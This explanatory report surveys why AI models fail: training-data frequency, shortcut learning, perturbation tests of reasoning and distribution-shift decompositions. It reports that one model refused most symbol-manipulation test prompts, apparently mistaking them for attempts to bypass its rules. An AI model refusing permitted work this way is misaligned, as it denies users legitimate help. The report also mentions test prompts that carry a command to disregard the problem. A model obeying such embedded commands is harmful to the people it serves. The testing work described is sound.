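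Image models show a similar pattern. Developers had advertised their ability to handle "zero-shot" tasks, for which they had received no specific training. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched five collections of captioned images for 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets to find out how new the content of those tasks was. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and a tagging program detected it in the picture. Both checks mattered because they often disagreed. A photograph may show a dog that its caption never mentions, for example, so it doesn't connect the word to the animal.

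Udandarao and colleagues studied 34 models that either matched images to text or generated images, and found that performance rose linearly as the number of training examples of a concept grew exponentially. When they removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, models trained on the rest still followed this trend. They concluded that much of the supposed zero-shot performance came from concepts that were already in the training data.

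Their curves average results over many concepts of similar frequency, which hides how much individual concepts differ. A rare concept may also be difficult for another reason, as when two bird species look almost alike. Frequency is therefore a good predictor of how a model will do on a thousand rare concepts, but much weaker evidence of why it failed on a particular one.

### Errors on common items

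Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, started from a model's errors and then checked the training data. They combined 758 things with 437 attributes, such as colours and actions, and asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 25 pictures of each combination they tested. A second AI model identified the content of each picture from a multiple-choice list. They counted a combination as a failure if fewer than 80% of the second model's answers matched the request. They tested single things first and added attributes only to those the generator could draw, so that they found the shortest description that caused each failure. The generator failed on 162 of the 758 single things.

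The researchers then counted how often each thing occurred in a random sample of one million items from the generator's training set. On average, the things the generator failed at were rarer than the others. But it also failed at some fairly common ones, including "sensor" and "badminton", for which it often drew distorted rackets or shuttlecocks. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor-quality data, the training method or the model's design could explain such cases, but they don't settle the question.

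The results for rare items also call for caution. The researchers attribute a failure to scarce data if the item's frequency is below a chosen fraction of the average. A few extremely common items can raise the average so much that most others fall below it, including many the generator can probably draw. The sample is also small compared with the training set of roughly two billion images. An item that never appears in a sample of a million could still occur up to about 6,000 times in the whole set, at 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues also warn that adding data may not fully repair a failure they attribute to scarcity.

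With text, complete absence hardly arises at the level of single words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained language models from scratch on four public corpora and found that each corpus contained almost every word in their benchmarks. The corpora differed in how often those words occurred. To measure that difference, the researchers used unigram cross-entropy (UCE):

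UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the benchmark. Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark text, and P(w) is its share of the training corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the corpus counts for 10 bits, and a word half as common counts for 11. The total is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in training. For the largest models, with 3.36 billion weights, ranking three of the corpora by this total predicted their order of accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison.

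Corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the vocabulary within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by how well the words fitted seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained models on equal amounts of text from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in UCE. In a second corpus, the gain was about 8 points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. But choosing documents by their words also changes the subject matter, so the result doesn't show that the words alone made the difference.

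The measure failed to rank the corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. This makes sense for arithmetic, at least, because a model that has learned to carry can add numbers it has never seen, and word counts don't show whether a corpus teaches carrying. By contrast, a model can't work out Dante's birthplace if it has never come across it, so the number of documents that mention it matters a great deal. The evidence that success rises with frequency in the training data is strong for facts, names and visual concepts, but much weaker for rules.

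### Searching the data

The simplest way to look for a skill's source is to search for exact phrases. A program indexes every run of, say, 13 words in the corpus and looks up the runs from the test. Kim and colleagues did this with samples of up to a million documents per corpus to check whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. For nine of their 12 benchmarks, under 0.3% of the items had a match in any of the samples.

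OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long stretches of a response from one of the institute's OLMo models that occur word for word in the model's training data. Within seconds, it shows the documents that contain them. This is possible because the institute publishes the full training data of these models. The tool's developers caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the response.

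A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the skill is missing. The corpus may contain the same information in other words or in another language, and if the task follows a rule, the model may not need to have seen the particular case. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible sums of two ten-digit numbers. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimates that the training data of leading models contains tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even if that data contained only such sums, it could include only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Yet the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested could do such sums.

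A successful search also doesn't prove that the model learned anything. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, the highest match rate was 11%, for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But the model receives the passage along with the question, so finding the passage in the training data doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no. Even a document that states a fact plainly may have too little effect on the weights, as suggested by BLOOM's 25% accuracy on facts with about ten matching documents. The model may also store the fact but fail to retrieve it. Shintani's transformer without position information got most of the sums it had trained on wrong.

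Influence estimates try to measure the effect of a document instead of its resemblance to the output. Let f be the model's score on some task and z a training document. If training gave z a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, the model would end up with slightly different weights, θ_ε. The influence of z is the rate at which the score changes as ε moves away from zero:

∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0

Researchers approximate this number because retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number from the effect of deleting the document, which is f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the weights after training without z. An estimate of one may be wrong for the other, and the effect of a group of documents isn't simply the sum of their individual scores.

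Influence estimates turn up sources that a phrase search would miss. Matlin and colleagues cite research showing that, when a model answers a factual question, some of the most influential training examples don't contain the fact but help by mentioning the same people or places, or the same kind of relationship. For a question about Dante's birthplace, such an example might be a page on where other poets were born.

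Acting on the estimates is harder. In an experiment that Matlin and colleagues discuss, Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten, which suggests that whole documents were too coarse a unit.

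Matlin and colleagues note that attribution works poorly when a model's accuracy is close to chance, since there is little performance to trace. The method is therefore better suited to explaining skills a model has than to diagnosing skills it lacks.

### When the data are secret

Outsiders usually can't search the leading models' training data, because the developers don't publish it. Public corpora can serve as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five of them and found that they largely agreed on which trivia questions had many supporting documents, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). For GPT-3, whose training data is secret, they scaled up the document counts from a similarly collected public corpus and found the same relationship between frequency and accuracy.

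This substitute covers only what developers take from the web. Dwarkesh argues that recent progress has come mainly from adding data one skill at a time, with at least hundreds of human experts producing examples and scoring guides for each skill. His essay is opinion and relies partly on job advertisements, but if he is even partly right, a skill that is rare on the web may be common in a model's later training.

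Behavioural tests can help identify what a model is missing. If a model fails a question from memory but answers it when the prompt includes the relevant page, it probably lacked the information. Testers can also compare tasks that differ more in frequency than in difficulty, as Wu and colleagues did with number bases. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of rare concepts called Let It Wag! and found that models trained on secret image collections also did markedly worse on it. Those collections probably also contain few examples of rare concepts.

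Developers sometimes disclose part of their training data, and one disclosure is relevant to a popular account of why GPT-4 was better at chess than GPT-3.5. In a talk for Sequoia Capital, Karpathy said that people had noticed the large improvement and attributed it to general progress. He attributed it largely to "a huge amount of chess data" in the pre-training set. Karpathy helped found OpenAI, but he didn't claim inside knowledge and said he had seen this on the internet.

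*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2023, supports part of the claim. An appendix quoted by Willison (2024) states that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games written as lists of moves. OpenAI included only games between players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, so someone chose the games deliberately. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of games or a comparison with GPT-3.5.

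A language model can learn to play chess from games alone. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model with only 50 million weights on chess games. Within a day, it played at an Elo rating of about 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Another model reached 1500 after a few more days.

In 2023, hobbyists found that one version of GPT-3.5 played chess at a rating of around 1800, considerably better than GPT-4, which complicates Karpathy's account of the two models. Prompting may explain some of the difference, since Willison describes experiments in which three worked examples greatly improved a model's play. GPT-3.5 may also have trained on plenty of chess. Chess data plausibly gave GPT-4 much of its skill, but the claim that added data explains its improvement over GPT-3.5 remains unproven. Settling it would require counting the chess games in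 both training sets, or training a copy of GPT-4 without them.

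## Skills learned but brittle

Even with plenty of relevant training data, a model may learn a different rule from the intended one if both give the same answers on the training examples. Nobody will notice until the model gets inputs for which the two rules give different answers.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. The loss contains no other information about what the developer wants. Suppose that rules A and B give different answers on only a small share ε of the training cases. Their error rates can then differ by at most that share:

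|error(A) − error(B)| ≤ ε

If the right and wrong rules disagree on one training case in a thousand, learning the wrong one lowers training accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A large network can also memorise the exceptions and use the wrong rule for everything else. Which rule it learns then depends largely on which is easier for that kind of network to learn.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a brittle skill with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network trained for the paper learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location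 no longer predicted the shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have learned this rule.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on test cases from the training distribution but fails under other conditions. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

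Models can take shortcuts on text tasks too. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that sees [1, 2] become [2, 4] and [3, 4] become [6, 8]. The model may infer "double every number", or only "double the first number, then double the second". Both rules turn [5, 6] into [10, 12], so testing the model on [5, 6] can't show which rule it learned, but testing it on a list of three numbers would.

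People can also create shortcuts on purpose. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes "unlearnable examples", which are pictures with specially designed noise added. Networks trained on them do very poorly on ordinary test pictures, probably because the noise is easier to learn than the objects.

### A worked example with backgrounds and shapes

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels on equal numbers of pictures of each. In this training set, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of these pictures, but on only 50% of a balanced set, where half of each animal's pictures show grass and half show sand. A rule that uses only the animal's shape is right on 90% of both sets, because some animals are partly hidden.

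A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the model's confidence in each rule equals that rule's accuracy in training, the average losses are:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on balanced pictures | Loss in training | Loss on balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

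Training favours the background rule, even though its loss on balanced pictures is more than four times as high.

A network can also combine the two rules. The background gives odds of 19 to 1 for its answer and the shape gives 9 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds when they conflict are 19 to 9 in favour of the background, or about 68%. The best combination therefore always gives the same answer as the background alone. Shape changes the network's confidence but not its answers, so the network still gets only 50% of the balanced pictures right. An accuracy test would suggest that it had learned nothing about shape, although retraining just its last layer might be enough to let shape change its answers.

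More pictures of the same kind would not change these figures. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about real datasets, which usually still contain shortcuts after growing by several orders of magnitude. Adding balanced pictures would help, because once they made up more than a ninth of the training set, the background rule's accuracy on that set would fall below 90% and shape would become the better single rule.

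### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the cow example, learning the wrong rule improves the model's score on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. Because the doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, a network would have to use the ink to get the best possible training score. In practice, the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis before a doctor has drawn any marks.

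D'Amour and colleagues focus more on underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. If the shape rule in the cow example were also right on 95% of the training pictures, accuracy would not favor either rule, and an arbitrary factor such as the random starting weights could determine which one the network relied on.

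To look for this, the researchers trained models repeatedly and varied only such arbitrary choices, including the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The models had equivalent scores on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. This happened in every area they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Zhou and colleagues' ten addition models also performed differently from one another on sums longer than those in training.

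Repeated training can therefore help identify the cause of a brittle skill. If the data reward the wrong rule, every copy should have roughly the same defect. If the training process is underspecified, some copies will do much better than others on the stress test. A developer can fix the first problem only by changing the data or the training objective, but may be able to fix the second by picking the best copy. Repeated training is practical for small networks, but few developers would train a large language model ten times to diagnose a brittle skill.

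### Changing what should not matter

With only one finished model, testers can use a perturbation test. They change something about the input that should not affect the answer, keep the solution the same, and compare the scores. Comparing item by item is more informative than comparing averages. If b items go from right to wrong after the change, c items go from wrong to right, and there are n items in all, accuracy drops by:

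(b − c) / n

On 100 items, accuracy drops by 8 percentage points with either 10 new errors and 2 new successes or 20 new errors and 12 new successes. If the change had no real effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time and one at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about 22% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Language models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers need several attempts at each version of an item.

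A drop in accuracy that is too large to be chance still doesn't prove brittleness, because the changed items may be invalid, meaning that the original answer is no longer correct. This often happens when a language model writes the variants. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) put 5,673 generated variants of school mathematics problems through automatic checks, and 21% failed. Some of those checks relied on language models, so a few invalid items may have remained.

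The changed item must also be as hard as the original. Larger numbers, for example, make a word problem's arithmetic harder, so a model may get the answer wrong while reasoning exactly as before. Ideally, the change affects only the suspected feature, which in the cow example would mean pasting the same cow onto sand.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, is a well-known early example of brittle skills in language models. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates for generating new versions. Some versions included an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the small ones answers 185. Adding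 one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Chance can't explain a drop of that size. The criticism of the study's statistics concerns the smaller drops, such as those after a change of names and numbers. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 problems, and its scores on two independent sets of that size can easily differ by 8 points by chance alone. Small drops on such sets therefore need a significance test before they count as evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

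### Results from 2026

Golsefid used the same 100 problems to test newer models under increasingly severe changes. Scores on the changed problems give more weight to larger changes. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right and scored at least 96% after rewording, spelling noise, new formatting, or added irrelevant text. Google's gemini-2.5-flash was almost as steady. The small model phi4-mini fell from 72% to 47% under spelling noise, while gpt-4o-mini was robust to the noise but fell from 89% to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added. So irrelevant text, which had caused trouble in 2024, no longer affected every model, and the models it did affect were not simply the weakest.

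All four models did worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a command to disregard the problem. This is a doubtful perturbation test, because a model may fail by following the wrong instruction even if its arithmetic is sound.

Much stranger formats produced larger drops. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 alterations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Some change only the wording, for example by inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others spell each word backwards, alternate the characters of two problems, or write the text into a grid that the model has to read down one column and up the next. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how. The researchers used programs to confirm that the original text could be recovered exactly.

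| Model | Average drop in accuracy | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-7B | 53% | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% | Yes |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | No |

Claude's score dropped mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Its safety filters may have misclassified these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules. The score is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

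Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. That is possible, but most of the altered prompts also add a decoding task, and a model that can't decode the problem can't begin the mathematics. Tokenization makes decoding harder because it splits backwards or interleaved words into unusual pieces. All the models handled changes of wording relatively well, and the open ones did worst where they had to reassemble the text. Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems written around the edge of a rectangle. It produced an average of 27,000 tokens on them, close to the limit of 32,000, so some runs probably ended before the model had finished. Testing separately whether each model can restore the original text would show how much of the drop comes from decoding.

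In another experiment, which required no decoding, the researchers put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, which range from 7 billion to 120 billion weights, did worse on that problem than when it stood alone. Internal measurements of some models showed that they still gave between 10% and 16.5% of their attention, the weight a transformer places on earlier text, to the previous problems. This is better evidence of brittle reasoning because the last problem hasn't changed. It also suggests that a long decoding process could harm the mathematics that follows it.

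Even ordinary typing errors can lower a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" made almost no difference, so the drops were not caused by longer prompts.

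Wrong keys also lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy across four sets of questions, from 90.8% to 81.5% with extended reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they used only 100 questions from each set. If the four averages are independent, the 5.4-point gap between the two drops has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

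The mathematics results have a more serious problem, because a typing error in a number usually produces another number. If "14 apples" becomes "41 apples", a model that correctly solves the problem as written is marked wrong. In an analysis of swapped letters and digits, four smaller models went from right to wrong in 77% of the cases where the swap affected a number and 33% of the others. The 33% is still high, so these models are sensitive to misspelling, but the overall drop on GSM8K overstates how sensitive they are, because some of the altered problems no longer match the answer key.

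Skills stored outside a model's weights can also be brittle. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested agents that use websites and save successful sequences of steps, which the paper calls skills, for later use. The agents saved these skills on one version of a site, then attempted the same 355 tasks on another version or theme. With a method named ASI, success fell from 53.7% on the original sites to 41.8% on the changed ones, and to 15.8% when pop-up windows also blocked the page.

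The saved routines can't explain the whole fall. ASI called them only about 18 times per 100 tasks on the original sites and 5 times per 100 in the hardest condition, so most failures in that condition must have involved no routine. Pop-ups also add work, since the agent has to close them, and they reduced success to 24.4% even on the original sites. The clearest evidence that the routines contributed is that the share of calls that failed on the original sites rose from about 10% to 55% when pop-ups appeared. Running an agent without saved routines on the same sites would show how much of the remaining fall comes from the underlying model.

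### Scale or practice

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the altered AIME problems far better than the smaller open models did. They may be more robust because they are larger, or because their developers trained them on misspelled, scrambled and reformatted text. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the companies publish neither the models' sizes nor their training data.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, wrong keys lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points but made almost no difference to Llama-3.3-70B in one sample of 100 questions. Swapped letters still lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13 points. Size seems to help, although the two models come from different releases and may also differ in their training. Another result points towards familiarity. Scanning errors, such as confusing similar-looking characters, broke words into even more unusual tokens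 than swaps did, yet the larger model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 91%, compared with 79% for swaps. Zhu and colleagues think the model had seen the pieces left by scanning errors before, but they didn't search its training data to check.

A model may be robust to one harmless change but not to others, which would be unusual if robustness were a general product of scale. GPT-5.4 barely suffered from reversed and interleaved text but lost at least 9 points to wrong keys. This is only a hint that robustness is specific to the kind of change, because the two studies used different questions and settings, and only the study of reversed and interleaved text told the model how the text had changed.

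A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. A developer would train models of several sizes on the same text, with and without added examples of one kind of perturbation, such as swapped letters. The test would include swapped letters and other kinds of perturbation absent from all the training data. If scale is responsible, larger models should do better on all of them, even without the added examples. If practice is responsible, the added examples should help models of every size, but mainly with swapped letters. If both effects appear, the experiment would measure their relative size.

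Developers can train a model on the 13 alterations in a published perturbation test, so a later model's high score may show only that it was trained on them. Go programs trained against known attacks, for instance, remained vulnerable to new ones. Testers can guard against this by keeping some perturbations secret or inventing new ones for each model.

### The comparison with people

One objection to all these tests is that people fail under odd formats too. Few people could solve a competition problem written in a zigzag without copying mistakes, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't do mathematics. People and animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart. Rats see colour poorly, and these were smelling the paint instead. Students who memorise a textbook can likewise do better on a multiple-choice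 exam than those who understand the subject.

The objection is strongest against tests whose designers assume, without checking, that a change is easy for people. Golikov and colleagues describe their alterations as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test of people. Human scores can be surprisingly low on tasks that look simple to their designers. In *A2RBench*, where the task is to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it, people got 68.5% of a sample right and the best model got 39.8%. That gap is large, but it would have looked about twice as large if human performance had been assumed to be 100%. A fair comparison also needs equivalent aids, so if people get pen and paper, a model should get enough tokens to write the text out again.

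Defenders of the tests can reply that people and models respond to different changes. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that missing context harms people's judgement much less than a network's. The Yale Review adds that for people, doing well at one task is often a good guide to how they will do at similar tasks, whereas a model can solve advanced problems and fail at elementary ones. If a student can do algebra, an examiner has good reason to expect correct addition, but less reason to expect it from a model that can do algebra.

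Comparing a model with people matters less to a developer who wants to repair it, because whether a skill is brittle depends on the task's rule, not on how well people do. If a homework helper miscalculates whenever a pupil mistypes a word, it has a defect that its developer should fix, even if some teachers would have trouble with the same sentence.

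## Dividing a drop in performance by training coverage

A perturbation test changes only one thing about the input, but many things change at once when a model goes into use. For example, users raise topics that training barely covered, and the correct answers to some familiar questions change. A developer who has marked cases from both training and use can calculate how much of the rise in errors comes from each kind of change.

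### Three terms

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose such a calculation, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It compares the training distribution, P, with the target distribution, Q, which covers the cases the model meets in use. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on cases from P with input features x, and R_Q(x) its average error on cases from Q with the same features. R_P is measured on cases the developer kept out of training, so memorised answers don't distort the comparison.

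R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are only comparable for features that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore add a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over the three distributions, the rise in error is:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms always add up to the whole rise.

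| Term | What makes it large | Remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | The target has more of the familiar cases that the model already found hard | Give those cases more weight and retrain |
| Changed relation: E_S[R_Q − R_P] | The same features now go with different answers | Label new data, or add a feature that explains the difference |
| Coverage: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training | Collect such cases and retrain |

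The density of S is:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of x in training and in use. When x falls into a few groups, they are each group's share of the cases. If either is zero, s(x) is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop trains a model to answer customers' questions about delivery (group A), refunds (B) and warranties (C). After training, the shop changes some of its refund and warranty rules, and far more customers start asking about warranties.

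| Group | Share in training | Share in use | Share in S | Error under training conditions | Error under target conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .70 | .10 | .32 | .05 | .05 |
| B | .28 | .40 | .61 | .20 | .25 |
| C | .02 | .50 | .07 | .40 | .60 |

The overall error rises from .099 to .405. To find S, the shop calculates pq/(p + q) for each group. For deliveries, this is .70 × .10 / .80 = .0875, and the other two groups give .1647 and .0192. Dividing each figure by their sum gives the shares in the table. Averaged over S, the error is .1658 under training conditions and .2103 under target conditions, so the terms are:

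- Hard cases: .1658 − .099 = .067
- Changed relation: .2103 − .1658 = .045
- Coverage: .405 − .2103 = .195

The coverage term makes up 64% of the rise, but not all of it comes from thin coverage. If the warranty rules had not changed and the error on warranties had stayed at .40, the coverage term would have been .109. The other .086 comes from the new rules. It falls in the coverage term because S gives warranties only 7% of its weight, so the changed-relation term includes little of their effect. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring part of the shift in inputs under training conditions and the rest under target conditions is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

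The choice of S matters less here. Another definition in the paper makes s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which gives terms of .074, .045 and .188. The paper's conclusions also changed little with the definition.

Real cases rarely fall into three neat groups. With dozens of features, estimating p(x) and q(x) directly is hard, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the features whether a case comes from training or from the target. Its output, π(x), estimates the probability that a case comes from the target. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of training and target cases, an accurate π(x) equals q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Weighting each training case by π(x) then makes the training set resemble S, and weighting each target case by 1 − π(x) does the same for the target set.

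In the shop example, π is .125 for deliveries, .588 for refunds and .962 for warranties. Multiplying these by the training shares gives .0875, .1647 and .0192 again. If the target supplies a share α of the pooled cases rather than half, both weights are divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).

### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, with models that predicted whether a person had a job. In one study, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, to 61% in Maryland. In two others, they trained the model on a sample with too many young people and tested it on the general population. They also analysed two networks that classified buildings and land use in satellite images. The table gives the terms as percentage points of accuracy lost.

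| Study | Hard cases | Changed relation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Training only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Training with too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The changed relation between features and employment accounts for about three quarters of the drop in Maryland. People with the same recorded features were not equally likely to have a job in the two states, because Maryland's residents were better educated and the data left education out. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew what to add, however, because they had removed education themselves to create the shift. The decomposition indicates that a feature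 is missing, but an analyst has to work out which one.

Coverage is the largest term in both age studies, but the remedies differed, so knowing the largest term isn't enough to choose one. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the researchers fitted a new model on people of all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. When the data contained too many young people, they gave the older ones more weight, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80% without any new data. The sign that reweighting might be enough was the larger hard-cases term in the second study, but at 2.03 points, with a standard error of between 0.67 and 1.13 depending on the method, it is fairly weak evidence. Checking the ages in the training data would have been more reliable.

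Reweighting may also have worked so well because the model was simple. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and each tree was at most two splits deep. A model that simple has to fit one age group worse to fit another better, whereas a large network might fit both well and gain less from reweighting.

The satellite images for training dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues compared standard training with DANN, which trains a network to form internal features that look alike in both periods. They used these internal features as x, rather than the images themselves. For the standard network, the changed-relation term was close to zero, which suggests that the main problem was a different mix of inputs. DANN addresses that problem and shrank the two terms for shifts in inputs from 7.44 points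 to 1.74. But it did no better on the target images, because the changed-relation term grew to 5.29 points. Features that looked the same in both periods no longer corresponded to the same kinds of building or land use. Cai and colleagues infer that forcing the features to match may have been inappropriate for this data, but the comparison doesn't supply a better method.

### Other ways to divide the change

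In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) consider it too coarse to split a drop into only two kinds of change. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and allow for a change in each causal mechanism in it. They estimate the error for every combination of changed and unchanged mechanisms. Each mechanism's share of the drop is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average increase in error when that mechanism changes, taken over all the orders in which the changes could occur.

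In the shop example, the two possible changes are to the mix of questions and to the rules. If the mix changes first, it adds .186 to the error, and the new rules then add .120. If the rules change first, they add only .018, because few customers are asking about warranties yet, and the new mix then adds .288. Averaging over the two orders gives .237 for the mix and .069 for the rules.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler split, in which the mix always changes first. The same data therefore lead to three different answers.

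| Method | Change in what customers ask | Change in the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| DISDE (hard cases and coverage combined) | .261 | .045 |
| Shapley values | .237 | .069 |
| Mix first, then answers | .186 | .120 |

The new rules account for 15% to 39% of the rise, depending on the mix of questions assumed. Every calculation is correct; the results differ because the new rules cause more errors when many customers ask about warranties. For a shop that wants to know how many of its present errors would disappear if the model learned the new rules as well as it knew the old ones, the right figure is .120, which assumes the present mix.

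That figure has a practical weakness because it depends on the model's error on warranty questions under the old rules, which the shop must estimate from 2% of its training cases, or 20 questions in a sample of 1,000. If training had contained no warranty questions, the shop could not calculate the figure at all, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume this doesn't happen. DISDE would still work, because S would leave out warranty questions and all the errors on them would go into the coverage term.

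Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and tested it on hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of this to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training data then closed 36.6% of the performance gap. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available patients from the South, alone or together with the original data.

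The method depends heavily on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two causal histories produce exactly the same drop in performance but require opposite attributions. An expert has to supply the graph because the true history generally can't be determined from data alone.

An average can also hide who is affected. In the shop, customers asking about deliveries notice no change. Singh and colleagues address this with SHIFT, a two-stage statistical test. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop worth worrying about. The first stage tests whether any group of at least that size had a larger drop, either because its inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and answers did. If so, the second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the drop.

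Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a network that predicted whether people had public health insurance. The network's accuracy was on average 13.7 points lower in Louisiana than in Nebraska. SHIFT's test for changed relations identified a group, about half of the people in Louisiana, for whom accuracy fell by a total of 19.4 points. The second stage identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that group and those variables gave a score of 74.8, compared with 73.0 for retraining on everyone, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence for the targeted update.

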